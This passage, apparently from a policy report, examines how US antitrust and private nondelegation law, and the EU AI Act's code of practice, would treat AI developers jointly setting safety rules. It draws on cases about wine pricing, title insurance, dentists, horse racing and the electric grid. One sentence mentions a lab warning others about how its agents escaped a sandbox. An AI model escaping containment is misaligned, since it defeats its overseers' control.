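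The weak sanction also leaves companies with a reason not to file. Filing a notice and then withdrawing it alerts the FDA to a doubtful ingredient, while a company that never files may escape attention entirely, since the agency can't prioritize a substance it doesn't know about. Honest companies would probably comply, and large food manufacturers might insist that their suppliers do, but a company with something to hide could still do better by not filing.

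The FDA may have proposed so little because it doubts that it can do more. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) predicts a legal challenge, noting that the agency acknowledged in 2016 that it lacked "express statutory authority to require companies to submit GRAS notices". A court would also give the agency's new reading of the law less weight than it once might have, because the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies on unclear statutes in 2024. Congress could remove the doubt by law, but according to Gibson Dunn, none of the GRAS bills before it had sponsors from both parties as of August.

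The FDA set 9 December 2026 as the deadline for public comments. *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (Sherman, 2026) reports that FDA officials repeated in October that qualifying ingredients would stay exempt from approval before sale. A final rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and companies would then have 18 months to comply. Even if the FDA published the rule on 1 January 2027, companies could lawfully keep their GRAS decisions to themselves until September 2028.

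## Title insurance and dentistry: when US antitrust law says a state has really supervised

In the food ingredients case, a judge held that the FDA's power to act later was enough to make the system lawful, even though companies didn't have to tell the agency about their decisions. Antitrust courts are stricter with competitors who agree on a rule and claim that a state supervises it. They look at what state officials did with the rule and don't count powers the officials never used. The Supreme Court developed this standard, called active supervision, in cases about wine, title insurance and teeth whitening. AI developers who want to agree on safety rules may have to meet it too.

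### Why competitors who share a rule need protection

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, without weighing their effects. They judge most others by the rule of reason, comparing the harm to competition with any benefits to it. A business that loses money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times its losses.

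A safety standard can restrain trade too. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit learned that the National Electrical Code might approve plastic conduit. They sent 230 recruits to the annual meeting of the private association that writes the code, where they helped vote the proposal down. The steel makers later argued that they were only trying to influence the many governments that turn the code into law. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Allied Tube* (1988) because companies with a financial stake in the standard had helped to decide it.

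States may still replace competition with regulation. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Court let California restrict raisin sales under a plan that growers had drawn up, because a state commission had to approve such plans after public hearings. It reasoned that Congress meant the Sherman Act to restrain private conduct, not state action. This protection, known as state-action immunity, covers private companies only when the restraint on competition is really the state's own.

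The U.S. Supreme Court set the test for antitrust immunity in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980). California required wine producers and wholesalers to file their prices with the state, and it forbade wholesalers to sell at any other price. In 1978 it charged a wholesaler, Midcal Aluminum, with selling 27 cases of Gallo wine below the filed prices. The Court sided with Midcal. It held that a restraint on competition is immune only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of allowing it and actively supervises that policy.

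California met the first condition because its statute plainly allowed private price setting. It failed the second because it punished wholesalers who charged other prices but never checked whether the set prices were reasonable. The Court called this a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over a private arrangement.

### Ticor: rates that took effect because nobody objected

California had not assigned its officials to review wine prices. Twelve years later, the Court considered states whose officials could reject rates set by private companies but had barely reviewed them.

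Title insurance protects property buyers against hidden defects in ownership, such as a forged deed. Before issuing a policy, the insurer searches the public records. In 1985 the FTC accused six of the largest title insurers of fixing their fees for these searches through rating bureaus, private bodies that the insurers ran under state licences. One insurer settled, and the other five, which together had 57% of the industry's revenue in 1982, fought the case.

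The states used what lawyers call a negative option, which treats silence as approval. A bureau filed its rates with the state insurance office, and the rates took effect unless the office rejected them within a set period, such as 30 days. Four states were still in dispute when the case reached the Supreme Court. An administrative judge had found that officials in those states gave the rates minimal scrutiny.

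| State | What officials could or had to do | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Could audit the bureau and hold hearings | Did neither. One official studied a 20% increase with care in 1981, but testified that he lacked authority to question expenses he thought high |
| Wisconsin | Had to examine the bureau regularly; could reject rates after a hearing | Did neither. Approved rates in 1971 and received the supporting evidence in 1978 |
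| Arizona | Had to examine the bureau at least every five years | Never did. Announced an investigation in 1980 and did not carry it out |
| Montana | Could reject rates within the set period | Let the bureau's only major filing take effect at once, on condition that it sent profit data, which it apparently never did |

The insurers argued that in Wisconsin and Montana a regulator's inaction counted legally as approval. An appeals court had ruled for them in all four states. The court thought a state supervised enough if it staffed and funded a programme, gave officials real power and showed some basic activity.

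In *FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co.* (1992), the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that the "mere potential for state supervision" cannot replace a decision by the state. Companies claiming immunity must show that officials took the steps needed to determine the details of the rates. In Wisconsin and Montana, officials had at most checked the arithmetic. The Court denied immunity in those two states and sent the questions about Connecticut and Arizona back to the appeals court.

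The justices asked whether the rates were the state's own choice, not whether they were fair or the regulators competent. The test was meant to make the state take political responsibility for the rates it chose. Wisconsin, Montana and 34 other states had urged the Court to keep the immunity narrow, because they did not want to answer for price fixing they had not meant to approve. The Court also left room for lighter methods, such as checking a sample of filings, and for an occasional lapse.

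Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected in dissent that a company can't control how hard officials work. Two companies could behave identically under identical statutes in different states, yet one could owe triple damages because its regulator neglected its duties. Justice Antonin Scalia, who joined the majority, conceded that companies would abandon some state programmes rather than take that risk.

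This is unfair, but the insurers could have done something about it. Wisconsin asked their bureau for evidence, and the bureau took seven years to send it while the new rates stayed in force. A company that wants protection can supply its evidence promptly and ask for a written decision before it acts.

The federal toy statute also treats silence as approval, but it does not have to pass this test, because Congress wrote it. *Ticor* is still a good reason not to treat the Consumer Product Safety Commission's silence as a judgement about safety without first asking what its staff did during their 90 days.

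### The dentists who regulated their competitors

North Carolina's dental board was an official state agency whose members swore an oath of office. Six of the eight had to be practising dentists elected by other dentists. In the 1990s the state's dentists began whitening teeth, often for substantial fees, and by 2003 people without dental licences were doing it for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers.

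From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering these competitors to stop, many of which warned that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. It also wrote to shopping malls that rented them space. The statute did not mention teeth whitening, but the letters drove the non-dentists out of the market. The FTC brought a case in 2010, and the board claimed immunity as part of the state.

The Supreme Court, in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), rejected that claim. When people who compete in a market control the body that regulates it, the state must actively supervise them, whatever it calls the body. The Court listed the few requirements that apply in every case:

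1. The supervisor must review the substance of the decision, and not just the procedure behind it.
2. The supervisor must have the power to veto or modify the decision.
3. The state must actually decide, because a power it might have used is not enough.
4. The supervisor must not be an active participant in the market.

Otherwise the test is flexible, and a supervisor doesn't need to get involved in daily business. North Carolina had a commission, appointed by the legislature, that might have supervised the board, since it had to approve the board's formal rules. But the board never wrote a rule about teeth whitening. It sent letters instead, so the commission had nothing to review. An AI regulator with a veto over safety frameworks could have the same problem if a developer made its important choices in internal memos or in how it interpreted its framework.

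Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Scalia and Justice Clarence Thomas. He thought that a state agency was part of the state and that this settled the case. He also asked how many dentists it takes to control a board, and whether a dentist who stops practising for one term still counts as a competitor. He pointed out that accountants on a dental board would be less tempted to favour dentists but would know little about dentistry.

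An AI regulator would have the same difficulty finding independent experts. Under the Court's test, somebody without a stake in the market must hold the veto, but the test doesn't stop an agency from consulting developers' staff or hiring them once they have left.

Losing immunity did not by itself make the board's conduct illegal. The FTC held a separate hearing on whether the board had unreasonably restrained trade, and found that it had. It rejected the board's safety argument, citing extensive evidence suggesting that non-dentists could whiten teeth safely. A joint rule that fails the active supervision test is subject to antitrust law like any other agreement, but may well comply with it.

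### Self-regulation under a federal statute

State-action immunity protects state policies. When private bodies make rules under a federal statute, courts ask how far Congress meant that statute to displace antitrust law.

Harold Silver owned two small securities firms in Dallas that relied on direct telephone wires to larger firms for current prices. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut the wires. It gave Silver no warning and repeatedly refused to tell him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that cutting the wires would normally be an illegal group boycott. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 complicated the case by requiring exchanges to regulate their own members.

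Under that Act, government was meant to stay in the background. William Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the 1930s, said it would keep a loaded shotgun "behind the door". The SEC could order an exchange to change its rules, but it could not review how the exchange applied them to someone like Silver. The Court therefore let the Act displace antitrust law only as far as necessary for the Act to work. The exchange could have rules about wires, but it lost because nothing in the Act's aims required it to punish an outsider without an explanation or a hearing.

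The exchange won in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange, Inc.* (1975), a case about the fixed commissions its members charged. The Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not apply to the commissions because the SEC had authority over them and had used it. A concurring opinion cautioned that an agency's unused power over an exchange's rules does not necessarily protect those rules from antitrust law. If a federal law let AI developers write joint safety rules without an express antitrust exemption, the developers' protection would also depend heavily on whether an agency reviewed both the rules and how they were applied.

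### Which AI safety rules are agreements

Section 1 covers only agreements, so a developer that decides alone to test its models longer or release them later does not violate it. Nor do several developers violate it by obeying the same statute. In *Fisher v. Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a city's rent limits do not become an agreement among landlords just because the landlords all have to obey them.

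California enforces SB 53 much as it once enforced wine prices, by punishing companies that depart from privately written terms it has not reviewed. But SB 53 doesn't need antitrust immunity, because OpenAI's framework binds only OpenAI, whereas one wholesaler's posted price bound every wholesaler in its area. If SB 53 did need immunity, it would fail the supervision test, because no state official can veto or modify a framework.

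Companies can face antitrust action for making public offers to each other. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to propose a truce in a price war. An AI developer that promises to slow down if its rivals do the same runs some of the same risk, although the FTC might treat a safety proposal more leniently.

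A joint rule on testing would be an agreement, but probably a defensible one if it only gave developers a common way to measure danger. The antitrust risk grows if the signatories bar each other from releasing models that fail a shared test, or refuse to deal with outsiders that haven't taken it. Large companies could then design a test that smaller rivals cannot afford, much as the steel makers used the electrical code against plastic.

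A joint limit on the pace of development is riskier still. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that it could look like an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The Justice Department brought a broadly similar case in 1969, when it sued the big American carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled.

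AI developers would reply that the carmakers delayed a safety technology, while developers want to give safety research time to catch up. The difference is significant, but it may not be enough in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, but the Court rejected a defence that rested on competition itself being harmful, and left such arguments to Congress. Developers would probably need to show that their pact improved competition, for example by keeping customers willing to buy AI.

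### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for industry-wide coordination. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei wanted a waiver so that rival labs could discuss limiting their pace together. Within hours, Altman, xAI head Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis had backed versions of the idea.

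Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that, by 7 October, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A waiver for conversations would protect companies while they discussed a limit, but they would need more protection to adopt one.

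OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not think the companies needed a waiver to do so. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports that the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow down. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* adds that the three were reportedly working on an industry standards body. Lehane and Amodei could both be right, since Lehane was talking about existing discussions and Amodei about limits on development.

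Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies cooperate. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint about rules written by a few companies "behind an antitrust waiver". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that some lawmakers were worried about this too.

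Other officials thought existing law already allowed enough cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, promised a meeting to any lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. A company can't tell from either remark whether a particular limit on training would be legitimate.

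Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but it applies mainly to an exemption that leaves the companies in charge. Active supervision exists to deal with the same danger. A public body without a stake in the market could review each joint rule and reject any that did more to exclude competitors than to reduce risk.

### Other ways to get legal cover

In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said in a statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement would help a lab that wanted to warn others how its agents had escaped a sandbox. But according to Mondaq, it doesn't necessarily cover coordination on capabilities, the pace of development or release dates.

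The agencies have had no general guidelines on collaboration between competitors since they withdrew theirs in December 2024. They asked for views on a replacement in February 2026, and the comment period closed in May, but they had not issued one when AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* later appeared.

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. They must describe the plan in advance, so an official at least looks at its substance. But the letter does not approve the plan, and the department can change its mind. State attorneys general and injured competitors can also still sue. A letter might be enough for a shared testing method, but it would be weak protection for a slowdown that cost other businesses billions of dollars.

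Congress can give firmer protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already limits the antitrust risk of some joint ventures, but Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial. The act suits joint research much better than agreements to limit research. In September, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff were proposing a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. According to Asianet Newsable, the exemption had reportedly gone into the annual defence bill. As described, it would protect warnings between labs but not a joint limit on development.

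A state could also try to extend its own antitrust immunity to developers. It would need a statute that clearly allowed them to agree on limits, and an independent agency that examined and approved each limit. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides this. Even a well-designed statute might face legal problems, because one state would be authorising a slowdown that affected customers across the country.

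The simplest legal route is for government to set the limit itself. Developers that merely obeyed it would not need a waiver, and antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a law. But legislators or an agency would have to decide how fast AI development should go, which is harder than reviewing a limit the companies proposed.

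## Horse racing and the electric grid: narrow and full review of private rules

If Congress let AI companies propose safety rules for their whole industry, the arrangement would have to satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine, even if Congress also exempted it from antitrust law. The doctrine requires private bodies that make or enforce federal rules to stay subordinate to a public agency. Since 2021, horse owners, racetracks and several states have been fighting in court over what "subordinate" means, and federal appeals courts disagree about part of the answer.

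### Two statutes on coal

In 1935 Congress let the coal industry set its own working hours. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on a maximum with representatives of more than half of the miners, the limit applied to every mine, including those whose owners had refused to sign. The Supreme Court struck the statute down in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), calling this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the companies that wrote the rule could be competitors of others bound by it.

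Congress tried again in 1937 with a statute on coal prices. Boards of producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), because the producers now worked under the commission, which made the final decision.

In one case, no agency could change the industry's rule on hours, while in the other, the commission had full control over the proposed prices. Congress could not tell from either case what would happen if an agency could reject a private rule on some grounds but not on others.

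### The horseshoe rule that the FTC could not question

In 2019 more than 400 Thoroughbreds died of racing injuries in the United States, a much higher rate than in Europe or Asia, according to the legal news site SCOTUSblog. At the time, 38 state systems regulated the sport. Congress transferred much of this regulation to a private nonprofit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, through the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020.

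The Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025), a ruling by the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, describes how the Authority works. Five of its nine directors must come from outside the horse industry, and industry fees fund the Authority. It writes national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety, which override state law.

Every rule needs the FTC's approval. The Authority submits a proposal, and the FTC publishes it for public comment and then has 60 days to decide. Under the original Act, the FTC had to approve any proposal consistent with the Act and with the rules it had already approved. It could recommend changes, or issue a temporary rule if it had good cause, but it could not reject a proposal for being bad policy.

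One of the Authority's rules covered which horseshoes horses could wear in races. When some people objected, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's view. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, cites this exchange to show what was wrong with the original Act. Duncan sits on the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. That court held in November 2022 that the Act was unconstitutional because the FTC could not overrule the Authority's policy choices.

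The FTC's review had some value, since it could stop a rule that contradicted the Act. But the Act's aims, such as the safety of horses, were so broad that banning a type of horseshoe and allowing it could both be consistent with them. Only the Authority could choose between the two, and that choice was what mattered to horse owners.

### How one sentence repaired the rulemaking

About six weeks after that ruling, Congress amended the Act. The FTC may now "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules whenever it thinks this necessary or appropriate to further the Act's purposes. Congress borrowed the wording from the statute under which the SEC supervises private regulators of the securities industry.

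Three appeals courts have since found that the amendment solved the problem with rulemaking. The Act's opponents had argued that little had changed, because the Authority still wrote the first draft and the FTC still had to approve any proposal that was consistent with the Act. The Fifth Circuit replied that a private body may always propose rules, as long as the agency can overrule it. It added that the consistency check now covers policy too, because a proposal must also be consistent with the FTC's own rules, which the FTC can write itself.

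The opponents also objected that the FTC changes rules through a slow public process, so a bad rule could bind people for months before the agency fixed it. The courts thought the FTC could prevent this by delaying when new rules take effect. The Sixth Circuit also suggested that the FTC could hold back a proposal while it prepares its own version. The Act sets no deadline for publishing a proposal, and the 60 days start only when the FTC publishes it.

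Another worry was that the Authority would avoid review by sending guidance letters instead of writing rules, much as North Carolina's dentists did. The Fifth Circuit answered that such letters have no legal force and that the FTC can review them anyway.

This reasoning probably also protects the federal toy statute. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's review of revisions is about as narrow as the review that failed in 2022, but the Commission can also write stricter rules of its own. A toymaker could still argue that the Commission has no easy way to relax a revision it thinks is needlessly strict.

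### Why the appeals courts split over enforcement

To enforce its rules, the Authority can also issue subpoenas, search barns, impose fines and suspensions, and ask a court to order violators to stop. In doping cases, it hires another private organisation to do most of this work. The FTC gets involved only after the Authority has imposed a penalty. An administrative law judge can then consider the case afresh, followed by the FTC itself. By June 2026, the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings.

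The Fifth Circuit held in July 2024 that these powers were unconstitutional, and Duncan's 2026 opinion repeats the holding. He argues that by the time the FTC can review a fine, private investigators may already have searched someone's property, demanded their records and charged them with an offence without a public official's approval.

One of his examples concerns a veterinarian who left two buckets of a banned substance in his trailer. Investigators found them two weeks after the ban took effect. The Authority and the administrative law judge accepted that he had bought the substance long before the ban, had forgotten about it and had not tried to use it on a horse. The Authority still fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. The judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

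A penalty also takes effect at once unless the judge or the FTC suspends it, so a person can serve much of a ban before any official considers the case. In other cases, the FTC never reaches a decision. For example, one trainer whom the Authority fined $55,000 and banned for four years settled during her appeal.

The Authority's power to sue is even harder to defend. The Act lets the Authority seek an injunction in court without the FTC's agreement and gives the FTC no way to stop the case or review it later.

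Duncan imagines a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and issue tickets, which the police department and the mayor can later cancel. Anyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit, even though the mayor made the final decision on the fine.

The Sixth Circuit upheld the same provisions. Its chief judge, Jeffrey Sutton, relied heavily on the breadth of the states' challenge. They wanted the court to strike down the enforcement provisions for everyone, so they had to show that the Authority could never use them lawfully. Sutton gave the example of a jockey who whips a horse too often in full view of a camera. The Authority could penalize the jockey without a search or subpoena, and the FTC could cancel the penalty or suspend it during an appeal. If that penalty is lawful, the challenge to the whole scheme fails, although someone subjected to an abusive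 search could still sue over it. Sutton also noted that the Authority had never used its power to go to court.

The judges also disagree about what the FTC could do with its new power over the rules. The Sixth Circuit thinks the agency could use it to restrain an overzealous Authority, for example by limiting searches. Duncan accepts that the FTC could require investigators to have good grounds for a search. But he doesn't think it could make them get the FTC's permission first, because Congress gave the Authority the power to investigate, and an agency can't rewrite a statute.

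Sutton's jockey example is a good answer to the claim that every penalty is unlawful. Duncan has the stronger argument on investigations, because the FTC can't undo a search the way it can refund a fine. Congress could satisfy both courts by letting the FTC approve or stop investigations and lawsuits, but this would add work for an agency that has many other industries to watch.

### What *Consumers' Research* changed

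The Eighth Circuit sided with the Sixth in September 2024, though one of its judges agreed with Duncan about enforcement. The next month, the Supreme Court's order in *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association* (2024) suspended the Fifth Circuit's ruling while the justices considered whether to take the case. Before acting on it, they decided a dispute about telephone bills.

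American telecoms companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas and people on low incomes. A private company forecasts how much the fund will need each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the forecast to set the rate that companies pay. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025), the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement by six votes to three.

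The Court found that the FCC was in control. The FCC appoints the private company's board and approves its budget. The company has to follow the FCC's rules and makes no policy of its own. Its forecasts have no legal effect until the FCC has had a chance to review and revise them.

Under the FCC's rules, the rate takes effect if the agency does nothing for 14 days. In an antitrust case, the active supervision test would require proof that officials had actually examined the figures. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court found it enough that the FCC could revise the forecast. An agency can therefore satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine with very little supervision, provided it has the power to do more.

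Three days later, the Court set aside all three appeals courts' judgments on horse racing and told them to reconsider in light of the new decision. Two have done so, and neither changed its position. In December 2025, the Sixth Circuit likened the FTC's fresh review of penalties to the FCC's control over the forecasts. In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion, because a forecast has no effect until the FCC acts, whereas the Authority can search a barn without waiting for the FTC.

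Shortly after that ruling, Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* reported that the Eighth Circuit had not yet decided and that the Act was still in effect. An injunction still protected Louisiana. Texas, which hasn't joined the scheme, could not broadcast its races to other states.

Oklahoma, West Virginia and Louisiana had already asked the Supreme Court in May to review the Sixth Circuit's ruling. The Court's docket for *Oklahoma, et al. v. United States, et al* (2026) shows two extensions, which gave the other side until 28 August to respond.

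Some of the industry's complaints are about how the Authority is managed, not whether it is constitutional. In September 2026 Churchill Downs, which owns the Kentucky Derby, asked the FTC to review the Authority's governance, transparency and technology controls, according to *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator* (Tupikova, 2026). If the FTC agreed that the Authority was badly run, it could rewrite the Authority's rules but could not replace the directors, because only the board can remove them.

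### The electric grid: a regulator that can refuse a standard but not write one

After a blackout in 1965, American utilities formed a private body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write standards for keeping the grid stable. For decades, it had no legal power to punish a company that ignored its standards.

On 14 August 2003 power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, and a fault in the local utility's alarm software kept its operators from noticing. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. American and Canadian investigators found that companies had violated several of NERC's standards and recommended making the standards mandatory. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) later noted that NERC had also backed legislation for mandatory standards under FERC's authority.

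Congress passed that legislation in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. NERC still writes the standards, but a standard binds no one until FERC approves it. FERC must decide whether the standard is just, reasonable and in the public interest. It must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but it can reject a standard for being too weak, which the FTC could not do under the original horse-racing Act.

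FERC can also send a standard back to NERC with its reasons, or order NERC to write a new one on a particular subject, but it cannot write or amend a standard itself. This suits a grid that crosses a border, since Canadian regulators might not want to enforce rules drafted by an American agency. It also leaves the drafting to engineers who run the equipment.

FERC has more control over enforcement than the FTC has in horse racing. NERC and its regional partners can fine a company, but the fine can't take effect until the 31st day after they notify FERC. FERC can review the fine and can also enforce the standards on its own.

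FERC originally planned not to review settlements. It reversed that policy in 2008, according to Electricity Forum's *FERC proposes reliability standards, adopts penalty policy*, though it expected to let most settlements take effect. Unlike a horse trainer, a grid company therefore can't keep a case from the public regulator by settling it.

### The first 107 grid standards, and the delays since

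In March 2007, FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted but ordered significant improvements to 56 of those 83, according to FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007). It left the other 24 pending because it needed more information. Many of those 24 relied on regional groups to fill in important details. FERC approved only 27 of the 107, about a quarter, without ordering significant changes.

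FERC's power to order improvements let it make 56 flawed standards binding at once and have NERC fix them later. A regulator that could only approve or reject standards would have had to accept these as they were or leave the grid without them.

The repairs were often slow. One standard seemed to let utilities plan to cut off some customers if a single piece of equipment failed, and in 2007 FERC told NERC to clarify when this was acceptable. FERC sent NERC's proposal back in 2012 and approved a new version in October 2013, more than six years after its original order. A regulator able to write the standard itself could have settled the matter much sooner, though its rule might have been worse.

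NERC's drafting process partly explains the delays. A standard normally needs a two-thirds majority in an industry vote, so companies can vote down a rule that would cost them money. NERC's board can override a failed vote when FERC has ordered a standard, but it is reluctant to quarrel with the people whose expertise it needs.

Deadlines can speed up standard-setting. In April 2013 gunmen attacked an electrical substation in California, and in March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical security. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November.

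FERC has also been slow to use its powers. In February 2011 cold weather froze equipment at power stations in Texas and the Southwest, and millions of customers lost electricity. FERC and NERC staff investigated and recommended better preparation for winter. NERC published voluntary guidance, but FERC did not order a mandatory standard. After another cold spell in 2018, NERC began drafting one, but it was not ready when a much worse storm hit Texas in February 2021 and more than 200 people died. FERC approved the first winter standards that August, and they took effect in April 2023. Utilities might have had binding rules years earlier if FERC had given NERC a deadline in 2011.

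An AI regulator with FERC's powers could refuse a safety framework whose thresholds were too high. But the developer could keep releasing models while it submitted one slightly better draft after another, so the regulator would need a rule about what applies in the meantime. On the grid, an approved standard normally stays in force until FERC approves its replacement. A developer submitting its first framework would have no approved framework in force during the review, and nothing would take its place unless the law let the regulator delay releases or impose temporary terms.

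### The SEC's wider powers over FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, is the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. It writes rules and punishes brokers who break them, under SEC supervision. The SEC can change FINRA's rules, investigate brokers itself and take them to court. It can also remove FINRA's directors for cause, or stop recognising FINRA as a regulator.

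The racing Authority argued that its enforcement role was no different from FINRA's. Duncan rejected the comparison because the FTC has hardly any of the powers over the Authority's enforcement that the SEC has over FINRA's. He did not decide whether FINRA's role is constitutional.

FINRA tried to expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities through a fast procedure that would have taken effect before the SEC could review the decision. In November 2024, a different appeals court, in Washington, D.C., held that this probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine, because expulsion could destroy the firm before any public official had looked at the case. The court ordered FINRA to wait for the SEC's review before expelling the firm, but refused to halt FINRA's own proceedings in the meantime. The ruling was preliminary and concerned one severe penalty, so it doesn't settle whether FINRA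 may impose ordinary fines before the SEC reviews them.

### Which powers the courts treat as decisive

The table compares the agencies' powers. The entries for the FTC follow the Fifth Circuit's reading of the Act.

| Power | FTC under the 2020 Act | FTC since the amendment | FERC over NERC | SEC over FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrule a private rule as bad policy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write or change a rule itself | Only temporarily, for good cause | Yes | No, but it can order NERC to | Yes |
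| Review a private body's penalties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Investigate and punish violations itself | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replace the private body | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The first power is decisive for rulemaking. All three courts that examined the horse-racing Act after its amendment upheld the rulemaking because the FTC could now impose its own policy. Courts often call an arrangement lawful when the agency can "approve, disapprove, or modify" what the private body proposes. FERC can't modify a standard, but it can reject one on its merits, and no standard is binding until FERC approves it. That should be enough to make the arrangement lawful, and no appeals court has struck down the grid statute.

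The courts agree that a public agency needs the final say over enforcement but disagree about when it must step in. In the Sixth Circuit, full review of the penalty can be enough to uphold the statute. The Fifth Circuit also requires public control over investigations, charges and lawsuits. The Alpine ruling falls between them, requiring earlier review when later review could not undo the harm from a penalty.

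None of this is a serious obstacle to a law like SB 53. In the coal and horse-racing cases, people objected to rules that others had written for them. A developer that has to follow its own framework has little basis for objecting that a private rival is governing it.

SB 53 is also a state law, while the federal doctrine limits what Congress can delegate. States have their own versions, based on the same objection to private power over other people. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court ruled against a private foundation that charged cotton growers for a programme to eradicate the boll weevil, an insect that destroys cotton. SB 53 gives no developer that kind of power over another. The doctrine protects people from private rules, so it is also little help to a member of the public who thinks OpenAI's framework is too weak and wants a stronger one.

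Congress would face the problem if it let an industry standards body write safety rules for every developer, including small companies with no seat on its board, or if it let private verifiers fine developers or stop their releases. A public agency would need the power to reject the body's rules on their merits. To reduce the risk that courts in Texas and Louisiana would strike the law down, the agency would also need to control investigations and lawsuits from the start.

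## The European Union's code of practice: a voluntary code under a regulator with power to fine

In Europe, a public body controls investigations of AI developers from the start. The EU's 2024 AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, demand documents from developers, test their models and fine them. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, and a department called the AI Office does most of this work.

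As in California and New York, each developer writes its own safety framework. But the AI Act also requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models, whatever their frameworks say. The Commission can therefore act against a developer that fully complied with a weak framework.

### How the code fills in the AI Act

The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". These are versatile models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that are among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53.

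Under Article 55, the companies that provide these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, specifies which tests a company should run and how many days it has to report an incident, details that the article leaves out.

The AI Office organised the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including developers, academics and civil society groups, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Thirteen independent experts wrote the text, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is for providers of models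 with systemic risk.

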